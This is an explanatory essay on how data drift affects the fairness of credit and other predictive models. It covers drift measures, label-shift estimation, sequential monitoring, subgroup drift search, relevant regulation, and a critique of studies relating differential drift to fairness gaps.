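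Pfohl and colleagues argue that unequal performance is unreliable evidence of unfairness, even with unlimited representative data and the best possible model. They analyse six ways groups' data can differ, and in each case the best predictor can still perform unequally on at least one measure. Groups' data differ partly because their circumstances differ, such as their exposure to the social causes of ill health, and those differences affect how well even a good model performs.

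With base rates of 0.40 in A and 0.60 in B, 40 per cent of A's middle-band applicants and 60 per cent of B's would repay. A lender that knows each applicant's group and wants to make as few mistakes as possible should approve everyone who is more likely than not to repay, which means only the high band in A but the middle and high bands in B. The overall error rate is then 0.267 in both groups, while TPR is 0.533 in A and 0.867 in B. The TPR gap of −0.333 is therefore not proof of a badly fitted model.

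Forcing the error rates together can also cause harm. To bring A's TPR back from 0.756 to 0.867 after the covariate shift, the lender could approve 68 more people from A's low band, of whom about 14 would repay and 54 would default. Equal opportunity would hold again, but A's FPR would rise to 0.629, creating a new gap with B's 0.467.

Pfohl and colleagues therefore recommend comparing groups after adjusting for differences in their data. If B had the same mix of bands as A after the covariate shift, its TPR would also be 0.756, so the mix accounts for the whole gap. They tested this adjustment on American census survey data, comparing groups defined by race and ethnicity. For a model that predicted income, the recorded characteristics explained much of the difference in performance. For one that predicted enrolment in public health insurance, they generally did not. Unequal performance can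 thus result from differences in the groups' characteristics, but it can also be a sign that the same characteristics relate differently to the outcome in each group.

They acknowledge that a model can pass such a comparison without being good. For example, a lender who approved only the low band in both groups would pass, because the mix of bands would still explain any gap. Their argument also assumes that accurate prediction serves fairness and that the recorded outcomes are unbiased. They consider the first assumption justified when people at higher predicted risk benefit more from an intervention and there is no limit on how many can receive it. A hospital with a fixed number of beds does not meet the second condition.

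The opposing view focuses on the people who bear the errors. When the lender minimises its errors, each group has 80, but 56 of those in A are refusals of people who would have repaid, compared with 24 in B. Those people lose the same amount whether the cause is a careless model or the closure of a local factory. If being refused credit makes them poorer, it may also keep them in the low band.

Whether a gap is avoidable depends partly on what the lender chooses to record. The "best possible" predictor is only the best for a given set of characteristics. With only three bands, the lender can't distinguish the 30 repayers in A's low band from the 120 defaulters. A history of rent payments might identify some of the repayers, and the lender could then approve them with fewer defaults than if it approved the whole band. The lender could therefore have reduced the original gap even though the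 mix of bands would explain it completely.

Pfohl and colleagues are therefore right that a gap alone does not show that a model is faulty, but the lender may still have reason to change the model. Even if the lender is not to blame for the drift, keeping the old rule after learning of it is a choice. This also applies when the advantaged group loses. Once both base rates are 0.50, a fifth of the low-band applicants in each group would repay, yet the lottery gives loans to a fifth of those in A and none of those in B.

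## How can unequal drift be measured?

A lender can reconsider its rule only once it knows that its applicants have changed, and by then it may have turned many people away. Measuring drift regularly and separately for each group shortens the delay. Applications are available immediately, but repayment outcomes take months or years to observe, so some methods use only applications and others wait for outcomes.

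### Setting up the comparison

The lender first decides which groups to compare, preferably before it looks at the data. If it tries enough groups, chance alone will make one of them seem to have drifted.

Next the lender needs a reference window, the old data that it will compare new data with. The test data are the natural choice, because the lender used them to check its rule for fairness. But if applications vary with the seasons, it is better to compare this December with last December than with June. A reference window that moves forward every month can miss slow drift. If 1 per cent of A's applicants drop a band each month, neighbouring months always look alike, yet after two years about a quarter of the group has moved.

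The lender also has to choose which features to compare. The model's inputs and its score matter most, because a change in something the model doesn't use can't affect its decisions. For a continuous feature such as income, the lender divides the range into bins and uses the same bins for both groups and both periods. It then calculates a distance between old and new data within each group, subtracts one group's distance from the other's, and checks whether chance alone could explain the difference.

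### Four ways to measure the distance

The Jensen-Shannon distance compares the old distribution P and the new distribution Q with their average, M. It uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which for P and M is

D(P, M) = sum over all bins of P × log₂(P/M),

and the distance is

√(½ × D(P, M) + ½ × D(Q, M)).

The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. In the earlier covariate shift example, group A's applicants went from a third in each band to 50, 30 and 20 per cent. M is 0.417, 0.317 and 0.267, the two divergences are 0.0247 and 0.0251, and the distance is 0.158. Group B did not change, so its distance is 0. Deho and colleagues use this measure and treat 0.1 or more as significant drift. They took that threshold from the monitoring company Evidently AI, and they note that no threshold is universally accepted.

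The Jensen-Shannon distance ignores the order of the bands. If A's applicants had become richer, with 20 per cent in the low band and 50 per cent in the high band, the distance would still be 0.158, but A's selection rate would have risen to 0.80 instead of falling to 0.50.

Wasserstein distance measures how far people have moved on average, so it takes the order of the bands into account. If moving to the next band counts as one step, A's shift has a distance of 0.30 steps. Thirty applicants who fall from high to low add twice as much to the distance as 30 who fall from high to middle, whereas the Jensen-Shannon distance is the same in both cases. But Wasserstein distance doesn't show whether applicants moved up or down either, and it depends on units, so a lender has to rescale income and debt before comparing them.

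Many lenders use the population stability index, which is

sum over all bins of (Q − P) × ln(Q/P).

The population stability index for A is 0.139. A common rule of thumb treats values below 0.1 as stable and values above 0.25 as a major change. For small shifts, the index is about 5.5 times the squared Jensen-Shannon distance, so it adds little information beyond that distance. It also becomes infinite if a bin is empty in one period but not the other.

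Analysts usually apply these three measures to one feature at a time, so they can miss a change in how features combine. Suppose A's high earners used to have small debts and now have large ones, while the group's overall distributions of income and of debt stay the same. Each feature then has a distance of zero. A classifier two-sample test can detect such a change. The lender trains a second classifier to tell A's old applications from its new ones, then tests it on held-out applications. If the classifier is right about half the time, the test has found no difference. After A's covariate shift, a classifier that uses only the three bands does best by guessing "new" for the low band and "old" for the others, which is right for 350 of 600 applications, or 58 per cent.

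This test needs enough data to train the second classifier, which is hard to get for a small group. A high score also shows only that something has changed, which could be as harmless as a new postcode format. None of the four methods can detect concept shift, because they compare only the applications.

### Why small groups seem to drift more

Two samples from an unchanged population usually differ, and smaller samples tend to differ more. The following short derivation of the size of this effect uses only standard approximations and is not taken from a published paper. The population is divided into k bins with true shares p, the old sample has n people, and the new sample has m.

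1. For small differences, the squared Jensen-Shannon distance is about the sum over all bins of (P − Q)²/(8 ln 2 × p).
2. When nothing has changed, (P − Q)² averages p × (1 − p) × (1/n + 1/m) in each bin.
3. Dividing by p leaves 1 − p in each bin, and these add up to k − 1.

So noise alone produces

squared distance ≈ (k − 1) × (1/n + 1/m)/(8 ln 2).

The table shows the typical distance for ten bins, taken as the square root of this formula.

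| People in each sample | Distance from noise alone |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.18 |
| 325 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.057 |
| 10,000 | 0.018 |

With an alarm level of 0.1 and no real change, a group of 100 would set off the alarm about 97 per cent of the time, and a group of 10,000 almost never would. If A has 100 applicants in each window and B has 10,000, A will seem to have drifted by 0.16 more than B, which is as large as the distance for A's real covariate shift. Since minority groups are small by definition, a fixed alarm level will tend to make them look like the ones drifting. The population stability index has the same problem, averaging 0.18 in the smaller group from noise alone.

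A permutation test checks whether chance could explain the drift measured in a single group. The lender mixes A's old and new applications, relabels them "old" and "new" at random, recalculates the distance and repeats this thousands of times. The p-value is the share of shuffled distances at least as large as the real one. Chance would produce a distance as large as A's about 3 times in 100,000 with 300 applicants in each window, but more than a third of the time with 30.

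A significant result for A and none for B doesn't prove that A drifted more, because the lender may have too little data on B. To compare the groups, the lender can draw equally large samples from both, so that noise adds about the same amount to each squared distance, and then subtract one squared distance from the other. If A has drifted by 0.158 and B not at all, samples of 100 would give distances of about 0.24 and 0.18, a difference of only 0.06. The squared distances are about 0.057 and 0.032, and their difference, 0.025, is A's true squared distance. The lender can get an interval for this difference by resampling applicants within each group and window and repeating the calculation. If the interval includes zero, the lender can't tell from the data which group drifted more.

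### Estimating base rates before outcomes arrive

If the lender assumes a pure base-rate shift, it can estimate each group's new base rate without waiting for any repayments. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, introduce the problem with a pneumonia model. Doctors train the model when 0.1 per cent of patients have pneumonia, and some months later it predicts pneumonia for 5 per cent. They want to know the true rate, which may differ from 5 per cent because the model makes mistakes.

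Their answer uses the confusion matrix, a table of how often the model gives each prediction for each true outcome. For group A after the earlier base-rate shift, the method has three steps:

1. Measure TPR and FPR on old data with known outcomes: 0.867 and 0.467.
2. Measure the selection rate on new applications: 188 of 300, or 0.627.
3. Solve the selection-rate formula for the base rate: (0.627 − 0.467)/(0.867 − 0.467) = 0.40.

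The model need not be accurate, as long as its TPR and FPR differ. If they are close, the last step divides by a small number, which can amplify slight errors in the confusion matrix (*Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees*, 2022). The lender divides by 0.40, which multiplies any error in the selection rate by 2.5. With 300 applicants, the 95 per cent interval for A's base rate runs from about 0.26 to 0.54, which includes the old value of 0.50.

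The other common method is expectation-maximisation (EM), which works with the score itself:

1. Start from the old chances of repaying, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 in the three bands.
2. Average them over the new applicants. A now has 112, 100 and 88 people in the bands, so the average is 0.476.
3. Treat this average as the new base rate and adjust every applicant's chance to it, by multiplying the old odds of repayment by the new base-rate odds over the old ones. The low band's chance falls from 0.2 to 0.185.
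4. Average again and repeat until the estimate settles.

The estimates go from 0.476 to 0.458 and 0.444, and reach 0.401 after about 17 rounds. Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020) explain in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* that EM often does better because the confusion matrix discards information when it reduces each score to a predicted class, just as the lender's decision merges the middle and high bands. In their tests on artificial data and images, EM had a mean squared error 2 to 10 times lower, depending on the size of the shift. For the lender the gain is smaller, with the standard error falling from 0.070 to 0.058. EM also needs calibrated scores, because with badly calibrated ones it can settle on a wrong answer however much data it has.

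Asiaee and Aryan ran both methods separately within each group and found almost no difference between the methods. They concluded that estimating base rates was no longer the main difficulty once they had about 500 unlabelled cases per group. A lender whose model is worse at separating repayers from defaulters would need more cases.

All of this depends on the type of shift. The next table shows the results of both methods, and of simply averaging the old scores, for A's new applications after each of the three earlier shifts.

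| Shift in A | True base rate | Confusion matrix | EM | Average old score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base-rate shift | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.476 |
| Covariate shift | 0.41 | 0.083 | 0.143 | 0.41 |
| Concept shift | 0.333 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

After the covariate shift, the lender would conclude that hardly anyone in A repays, when 41 per cent do. It may not be able to detect the mistake from the applications. A pure base-rate shift to 0.143 would put 143, 100 and 57 of A's applicants in the three bands, while the actual numbers are 150, 90 and 60. With 300 applicants, a difference this small could easily be chance. The lender therefore needs at least a few outcomes, or good outside knowledge of what has changed, before it relies on any of these estimates.

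### Comparing the groups' scores directly

Another approach that needs no outcomes is to compare the scores the model gives each group. In *FairCanary*, Ghosh, Shanbhag and Wilson (2022) sort each group's scores from lowest to highest, divide them into equally large bins, and subtract the average score in each of one group's bins from the average in the other group's matching bin. The result has a sign, is in the same units as the score and, unlike a selection rate, doesn't depend on a threshold. To measure drift, an auditor can subtract the same difference computed on the training data.

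One test of the measure used an artificial model that predicts salaries for 20,000 job seekers a day. On the second day, a simulated bug recorded every woman with a postgraduate degree as a graduate, which lowered her predicted salary by $20,000. The average difference between women and men went from $156 to −$8,677, then recovered when the bug was gone. According to the paper, only a fifth of people have postgraduate degrees, so the average difference should have dropped by about $4,000. The example shows that the measure reacts to such a bug, but not that it gives the correct size of the effect.

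Ghosh and colleagues also report that conventional measures mostly missed the bug. At a salary threshold of $100,000, the selection-rate gap was about 8 percentage points, but they had set the alarm at 20. The problem was more the alarm level than the measure, because with about 10,000 people of each gender a day, an 8-point gap is far too large to be due to chance, and a significance test would have caught it.

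With a single bin, as in this test, the method compares only averages, and it would miss a group whose scores spread out evenly in both directions. Adding bins solves that problem but would never reveal A's concept shift. Ghosh and colleagues recommend using score comparisons alongside measures based on true outcomes.

### Tracking the gap once outcomes arrive

When outcomes are available, the lender can follow the fairness gap itself. Checking each month's gap against a fixed limit would miss a small but lasting change, and testing every month for significance would eventually produce a false alarm. Sequential tests are designed for repeated checks. One of the oldest is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which keeps a running total:

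new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + current gap − usual gap − allowance).

Subtracting a small allowance in each window stops ordinary variation from building up in the total. An alarm goes off when the total reaches a chosen level. With a usual gap of 0.02, an allowance of 0.005 and an alarm level of 0.31, a rise in the gap to 0.10 adds 0.075 to the total in each window, so the alarm goes off in the fifth window.

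Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, tested CUSUM on artificial patient data for 16 diseases, with three randomly generated cohorts for each. They compared patients who were uninsured or on Medicaid, the American public programme for people on low incomes, with commercially insured patients. They measured the gap between the two groups in windows of 1,200 patients, as the larger of the absolute differences in TPR and FPR. From the twentieth window, they made the model miss illness increasingly often in the uninsured and Medicaid group. They set the alarm level at a multiple of the gap's usual standard deviation.

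| Alarm level | Shifts detected | Average delay | False alarms | Windows per false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 standard deviations | 41 of 48 | 1.5 windows | 59 | 10 |
| 6 standard deviations | 40 of 48 | 2.5 windows | 27 | 21 |
| 8 standard deviations | 38 of 48 | 2.9 windows | 11 | 52 |

The delays cover only the shifts that the monitor caught. At the middle setting, all 27 false alarms came from one of the three random cohorts, and 7 of the 8 missed shifts came from another. Roy and colleagues conclude that an alarm level tuned on one population may not work on another. Three cohorts are too few to show how common this problem is, but the result is a good reason for a hospital to set the level using its own data.

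Their monitor also detects only a widening gap. It would miss a reversal in which the groups swapped places but the gap's absolute size stayed the same, so a lender should run one CUSUM in each direction on the signed gap. It would also miss a shift in base rates alone, so a lender worried about that should track PPV as well.

### Searching for the group that drifted

Drift may also affect a combination of attributes that the lender didn't think to watch, such as young women in private-sector jobs. *Detecting Interpretable Subgroup Drifts* (Giobergia, de Alfaro and colleagues, 2024) describes DriftInspector, a tool that searches for such combinations automatically. It lists every combination that covers at least 1 per cent of the training data. For each one, it compares the model's accuracy in an old and a new window, then divides the change by its estimated standard error to get a t-statistic.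 It raises an alarm if any subgroup's t-statistic exceeds 5.

That threshold is much stricter than the usual value of about 2 because the Adult census data yield 192,099 subgroups, and about 9,600 of them would pass a 5 per cent significance test by chance.

To test DriftInspector on the Adult dataset, the income labels of some people in a randomly chosen subgroup were flipped. DriftInspector missed 15 per cent of these drifts and gave a false alarm in about 2 per cent of the runs without drift. DDM, the most accurate of the methods that look only at overall performance, missed 25 per cent of the drifts. On photographs of celebrities, where the drift was added blur, DriftInspector missed 2 per cent and DDM missed 12 per cent. DriftInspector's advantage came mainly from small subgroups, since a drift that affects a tenth of the data or more also shows up in overall accuracy.

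Drift in small subgroups is still difficult to detect. In the Adult test, a subgroup of 1 per cent has about 40 people in each window. If the model was right for 85 per cent of them, its accuracy would have to fall to about 37 per cent to reach the threshold. The drifts tested were artificial and often drastic. When the tool does raise an alarm, the subgroups it lists overlap heavily. In one example, the subgroup with the added blur ranked 17th, behind many of its own subsets.

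Roy and colleagues found the same problem with intersecting groups. The largest gaps in their artificial data were between combinations of race and insurance, averaging 0.70. But the smallest of these groups contained only about three people with the disease, and by their formula the smallest gap they could reliably detect was 1.02, which is larger than the maximum possible gap of 1. They therefore recommend reporting the smallest detectable gap next to every result. For age, the smallest detectable gap was 0.33 and the measured gap was 0.11, so finding no significant gap for any disease is not evidence that the model treats age groups equally.

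### When explanations stay the same

Some companies monitor which features drive a model's decisions, on the theory that a model is still safe if it works the same way as before. A common tool is SHAP, which divides each prediction among the features that contributed to it. *FMMO* (Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan, 2026) tested this theory by adding noise to the recorded data while keeping the model fixed. One test added noise to age and race in the COMPAS data on criminal defendants.

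| Group | FPR before | FPR after strong drift | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protected | 37.8% | 70.4% | 63.9% | 59.8% |
| Privileged | 10.2% | 36.2% | 68.0% | 63.6% |

The gap between the groups' false positive rates, which count people wrongly labelled high-risk, grew from 27.7 to 34.2 percentage points, while accuracy fell by only about four points in each group. Age was not among SHAP's five most important features before or after the drift, so someone who checked only that list would have had no warning. This is not very surprising, because SHAP describes how the model uses its inputs, and the model had not changed.

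The privileged group fared worse proportionally: its false positive rate more than tripled, while the protected group's less than doubled. The type of drift matters too. Zafar and colleagues call this covariate drift, but noise that changes the records and not the people involves concept shift.

One paper proposes combining several monitors and raising an alert if any of them detects a change. One monitor looks for changes in the joint distribution of all features. The paper describes this monitor inconsistently, as both a classifier that separates old data from new and a method based on principal components. The combined system raised an alert in all 22 reported experiments, but every experiment contained drift, so the results don't show whether it would also raise alerts when there is none.

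### Late outcomes and missing group labels

Outcomes that arrive late can distort a comparison between groups as well as delay it. A borrower can default in the third month of a three-year loan, but the lender can't record full repayment until the end, so defaults are overrepresented among recent loans with a known outcome. If group A's members take out longer loans than group B's, A will seem to default more. The lender can avoid this by comparing loans at the same age, for instance by counting only defaults in the first six months of each loan.

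TPR and FPR are harder to measure because they require outcomes for rejected applicants. A lender can obtain some of these outcomes by approving a small random sample of people it would normally reject, though this leads to more defaults. Otherwise, it can track PPV, which requires only borrowers' outcomes.

Until outcomes arrive, some monitoring tools estimate performance from the model's own confidence. For A's borrowers after the covariate shift, the average score is 0.62, which matches their true PPV. After the concept shift, the average is still 0.65, although only 45 per cent of them repay. After the base-rate shift, it is 0.64, while the true PPV is 0.553. These estimates are therefore reliable only if the chance of repaying within each band has not changed, and the lender cannot check that until outcomes arrive.

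Data on group membership may also be missing. Roy and colleagues note that health records often lack this information or code it badly, and Asiaee and Aryan's method doesn't work without it. A lender that doesn't record ethnicity might guess it from names and addresses, but wrong guesses usually make a gap look smaller. If the groups are equally large and the lender assigns a random 20 per cent of each to the other, A's selection-rate gap of −0.167 after the covariate shift appears as −0.10. If the guesses get worse over time, the measured gap will shrink even if the true gap stays the same.

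Splitting groups further brings back noise. If A's 300 applicants fall into six equal combinations of sex and age, each has 50 people. Even with three bands, noise alone then gives a typical distance of 0.12, above the alarm level of 0.1.

### What the law requires

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 lets employers use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year, so a tool that stays in use must be measured repeatedly. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) describes the law as the first of its kind in the country. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate, comparing groups by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The city's rules let the auditor leave out categories with less than 2 per cent of the data, which avoids the noisiest results but leaves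 the smallest groups unmeasured.

If a hiring tool drifted as the lender's rule did, this audit would detect A's covariate shift, which would lower A's ratio from 1 to 0.75, but miss A's concept shift, which would leave the ratio at 1. A yearly audit can also come many months after the drift. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, and the law firm WilmerHale, in a November alert titled *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), tells companies to expect more aggressive enforcement from the department in general.

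The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, including those for hiring and assessing creditworthiness, to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform throughout their lifetime. It does not prescribe a drift distance, a fairness gap or a fixed interval. To address the lack of group data, the draft that Ghosh and colleagues quote allowed providers to process sensitive personal data for "bias monitoring, detection and correction", and the final version permits this for detecting and correcting bias, under strict conditions. Most duties for high-risk systems were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit.

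## Does a larger difference in drift produce a larger fairness gap?

A lender that measures drift separately for each group would like to use the results to judge how unfair its rule has become. Deho and colleagues tested whether the fairness gap grows with the difference in drift and concluded that it does not. Their experiment is broad, but it supports a weaker conclusion than theirs.

### The experiment

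Deho and colleagues used five datasets and split each into a training period and two test periods.

| Data | Records | Groups compared | Outcome | Training data | Test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University course NWF | 1,427 | Citizenship | Pass or fail | 2015–16 | 2017–19 and 2020 |
| University course ITF | 1,246 | Citizenship | Pass or fail | 2015–16 | 2017–19 and 2020 |
| Bank fraud | 319,672 | Age | Fraud or not | Months 0–2 | Month 6 and month 7 |
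| Adult | 45,063 | Gender | Income above $50,000 | Original data | Two altered copies |
| COMPAS | 6,172 | Race | Reoffending within two years | Original data | Two altered copies |

(The paper's text starts the second student period a year later than its table does. The fraud data are synthetic, but modelled on real bank records.)

On each dataset, Deho and colleagues trained four ordinary models: logistic regression, a support vector machine, a random forest and XGBoost. They also trained 22 models designed to be fair, using seven fairness algorithms. Three of the algorithms edit the data before training, and two adjust the decisions afterwards. Combining each of these five with each of the four ordinary models produced 20 fair models. The other two algorithms build fairness into the training itself and produced one model each. The researchers scored all 26 models on ten fairness measures,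 seven that compare groups and three that compare individuals.

They used Jensen-Shannon distance to calculate differential drift for each of the models' six most important features, then averaged the six values twice, once with their signs and once as absolute values.

In the NWF course, the features were counts of activity on the university's learning website. Important ones such as last login and quiz activity drifted strongly, and more so for the unprivileged group. The paper plots the results for one model, XGBoost trained on edited data:

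| Test period | Differential drift, without signs | Equalized-odds gap | Error-rate gap (unprivileged − privileged) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the pandemic | 0.15 | 0.07 | −0.06 |
| During the pandemic | 0.20 | 0.05 | +0.07 |

As the difference in drift grew, the equalized-odds gap shrank and the error-rate gap changed sign. The share of negative predictions that were correct differed between groups by as much as 0.28. In the bank-fraud data, by contrast, the four most important features hardly drifted, the difference in drift never exceeded about 0.03, and the models showed little unfairness.

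### Two conclusions that don't fit together

Deho and colleagues conclude that neither the size nor the direction of drift correlates with the unfairness that follows. But they also conclude that strong drift in important features, together with a large difference between the groups, is likely to make a model more unfair. If the second conclusion is true, the size of the drift must matter at least roughly.

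Within the student data, a larger difference in drift between groups went with a smaller fairness gap on one measure and a reversed gap on another. In the comparison between the student data and the fraud data, however, a larger difference went with larger gaps.

The comparison between datasets is weak because the two differ in many other ways. The age groups in the fraud data have equal base rates, which removes one common source of gaps. Fraud is also rare, so a reasonable model flags few people. If it flags 2 per cent of one group and 1 per cent of the other, the selection-rate gap is 0.01, even though one group's rate is double the other's. The fraud models could therefore have had small gaps regardless of the drift.

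The student dataset is too small for the comparison within it. Its 1,427 records cover six years, or about 240 students a year. If a fifth of the 2020 students were in the unprivileged group and the model misjudged 20 per cent of each group, the measured error-rate gap would usually fall between −0.13 and +0.13 by chance alone. Both −0.06 and +0.07 are well inside that range, and a change of 0.02 in the equalized-odds gap means very little. Deho and colleagues trained each model 200 times on resampled data, but they tested every version on the same students, so the repetition doesn't reduce this noise. Small samples also exaggerate the measured drift.

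The experiment uses five datasets with two test periods each, so it has only ten values of differential drift, no matter how many models and measures it includes. With ten points, a test would detect a true correlation of 0.5 only about three times in ten, so failing to find a correlation is weak evidence that none exists. Deho and colleagues also don't report a correlation coefficient. They draw a line from the origin to each point and report its gradient, which for the error-rate gap is −0.4 before the pandemic and +0.35 during it.

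### The direction of the gap

Deho and colleagues misinterpret the sign of the error-rate gap, since +0.07 means more errors for the unprivileged group. Their claim about direction still holds, because the unprivileged group drifted more in both periods but had more errors in only one.

With the correction, the error-rate gap moves 13 points against the group that drifted more as differential drift rises from 0.15 to 0.20. We would expect this if drift makes a model worse for the people whose data have drifted. Two noisy points can't establish that either, but the student data no longer look like a clear counterexample.

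The same paper has better evidence against predicting the direction of the gap. Deho and colleagues edited the features of the fraud data with one algorithm, then trained different models on the result. On equalized odds, the random forest disadvantaged the unprivileged group and the support vector machine favoured it, even though both models faced the same drift. A score calculated only from the data is the same for both models, so it can't predict the sign of both gaps.

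### Why size alone is a poor guide

The lending example has no noise and only one feature, but differential drift is still only weakly related to the fairness gap. In each row below, both groups start with a third of their applicants in each band. Differential drift is group A's Jensen-Shannon distance minus group B's.

| Change | Differential drift | Selection-rate gap (A − B) | Error-rate gap (A − B) |
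|---|---|---|---|
| A becomes poorer (50, 30 and 20 per cent in the three bands) | 0.16 | −0.167 | −0.01 |
| A becomes richer (20, 30 and 50 per cent) | 0.16 | +0.133 | −0.01 |
| 60 of A's applicants move from middle to high | 0.22 | 0 | −0.06 |
| A's base rate falls to 0.40 and B's rises to 0.60 | 0 | −0.08 | +0.067 |
| A's applicants repay less often within each band | 0 | 0 | +0.10 |

In the case with the largest differential drift, selection rates are equal and A has fewer errors than B. The two largest error-rate gaps occur in cases where differential drift is zero. These hand-picked cases show why a drift score can mislead a real lender, but not how often it would.

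A larger difference in drift does produce a larger gap if the type of change stays the same. Each of A's applicants who drops from the middle band to the low one means one fewer loan for the group, so twice as many drops produce twice the gap. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) reaches a similar result for a model's average loss when the mix of subpopulations changes. The effect depends on the size of the change, which is all that a distance measures, and also on how much the loss differs between subpopulations and whether the mix moves towards those with higher or lower loss.

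Liu's study of Cook County property values avoids this problem because it tracks prices, which move up or down and are also part of the fairness measure. Few lenders have a measure with both properties.

Averaging over several features loses more information. Suppose a lender records six features but decides almost entirely by income. If the groups' drift differs by 0.30 for income and not at all for the other five features, the average difference is 0.05. If it differs by 0.12 for each of the other five and not at all for income, the average is 0.10, although the lender's decisions hardly change. If the differences are averaged with their signs, a feature that drifted more in A can also cancel one that drifted more in B.

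The model in the student results uses a preprocessing step, a disparate impact remover, that edits features so that the groups look more alike. Deho and colleagues measured drift in the original features, which may differ from drift in the edited features the model received.

### The gap that was already there

Many models have a fairness gap before any drift occurs, so a line relating drift to the gap need not pass through the origin. Yang and colleagues showed that differences in how the groups' results change determine the change in the gap. A fair test therefore compares drift with the change in the gap rather than its final level.

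If group A's selection rate starts ten points below group B's, and drift raises A's rate by ten points while B's stays the same, the final gap is zero. Measuring only the final gap would suggest large drift with no unfairness, even though drift changed the gap by ten points.

Something similar may have happened in ITF, the second student course. The same combination of XGBoost and edited data had the largest selection-rate gap of the models compared, both at training time and in the first test period, but the smallest in 2020. Deho and colleagues rightly take this as evidence that nobody should call an algorithm fair without saying when. But the result also undermines their test of drift, because when a gap shrinks as the data change, that is an effect of the change too. They could have subtracted the gaps they measured at training time from the later ones.

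### What the drift consisted of

Deho and colleagues assumed that P(Y | X), the link between features and outcome, stayed fixed, because they had too little data to do otherwise. That assumption is hard to believe for 2020. Before the pandemic, a student who rarely logged in to the learning website might have been attending lectures in person. During it, the same low count more likely meant that the student had stopped working. The change could also have differed by citizenship, since some foreign students may have been studying from abroad after Australia closed its border. Salazar and colleagues warn that such one-sided concept shift can reduce fairness while accuracy stays fairly stable. A measure based only on features would not detect it, and the resulting gap would look unrelated to drift.

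In the Adult and COMPAS data the drift was artificial. Those records have no dates, so Deho and colleagues altered the most important features by an amount equal to

mean of the feature × k + c,

where k lies between 0 and 3 and c between 0.001 and 0.1. For a feature like age, with a mean of about 40, the top of that range is a change of 120 years. They also spread the alterations randomly across the demographic groups, which is a poor way to study drift that affects one group more. And if a person's recorded features change while the outcome stays the same, the link between the two changes as well, contrary to the paper's assumption.

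Four of the ten drift values therefore come from artificial changes, and four more come from two small courses at one university over the same years. Only the fraud data have both a large sample and natural timing, and in those data drift differed very little between the groups.

### Earlier studies on either side

Deho and colleagues say their result contradicts one earlier study and agrees with another. The study they say it contradicts is *Towards Fairness Through Time* (2021), by Castelnovo, Malandri and colleagues. According to Deho and colleagues, it trained three fairness algorithms on bank data, and all three failed demographic parity a year after deployment, when the data had drifted for certain groups. This one case of a gap following unequal drift doesn't conflict with the finding that unequal drift "may not always cause unfairness". Neither study shows how closely the size of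 the fairness gap matches the size of the difference in drift.

On the other side, Gardner, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-Institutional Transfer Learning for Educational Models*, transferred dropout prediction models between four US public universities with more than 200,000 enrolled students a year. A vote among models from other universities predicted dropout about as well as a university's own model and was no less fair. The researchers had spent a year converting the four universities' records to a common format, which probably helped. They didn't relate fairness to a measured distance between the universities' data, so the result could mean that drift did little harm or that there was little relevant drift.

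Deho and colleagues also state that no related work had measured the amount of drift, but one of the studies they cite did. Ghodsi, Alani and Ntoutsi (2022), in *Context matters for fairness*, predicted incomes in the 50 American states and Puerto Rico and calculated how far apart the states' data were. Their distance compares the average features of two datasets. They concluded that models perform better where the data are more similar, but their own summary of three states doesn't show this for fairness:

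| State | Total distance from the other states | Equalized-odds gap |
|---|---|---|
| North Carolina | 1.81 | 0.351 |
| Idaho | 3.00 | 0.173 |
| Massachusetts | 17.72 | 0.305 |

North Carolina, the state most like the others, has the largest gap. However, three states are too few to answer the question, and Idaho's figure is unreliable because its data include only about 48 Black residents. The distance is also calculated over each state's whole population, so it measures how much the data differ overall, not whether they differ more for one racial group.

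Two studies of change over time have conflicting results. *FEAMOE* (2022) trained a separate neural network on each year of American mortgage data from 2007 to 2017, then tested the networks on data from 2016 and 2017. Networks trained on older data were generally less accurate and had larger fairness gaps. However, a network trained on 2007 data may have learned a large gap from that year's lending, before any drift took place.

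In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) trained models on American census data from 2014 and applied them to later years. Accuracy fell on most of their prediction tasks, but the gap in selection rates between groups (the demographic-parity gap) stayed essentially constant. This makes sense if the outcomes changed more than the characteristics, as Chen and colleagues found for income between 2014 and 2018, because a fixed model's selection rates depend only on the characteristics it receives, while its accuracy also depends on the outcomes. The census result is therefore good evidence that drift can reduce accuracy without widening the gap in selection rates, but little evidence about gaps in error rates.

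### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Newer work has not settled the question. *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (John, 2025) asserts a correlation between drift and unfairness in credit data for 2015 to 2024, but gives no coefficient. The selection-rate gap by race stayed between about 0.01 and 0.03 throughout. John retrained the models every year, so the results don't separate the effects of drift from those of retraining, and the recession in the data was simulated. The models also seem to have predicted very few defaults at the chosen threshold, which would keep any gap in predicted defaults small.

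*A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (Adu Bonsu, 2026) compared two models across 158 subgroups of intensive-care patients. The correlation between how unusual a subgroup's data were and how much the models differed in performance on it was weak, at −0.14. This correlation doesn't concern drift over time or gaps between demographic groups, but it is a useful comparison because here too the distance between distributions was a poor guide to how models behave in a particular group.

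*DriftFair* (Hulcelle, Dong and colleagues, 2026) starts from the premise that ordinary drift detectors can't distinguish harmful drift from harmless drift. The method looks for regions of the data where a model is inaccurate and treats groups unequally, then checks whether more of the new data falls into them. The lender would first watch the middle band, where it misjudges about half of the applicants.

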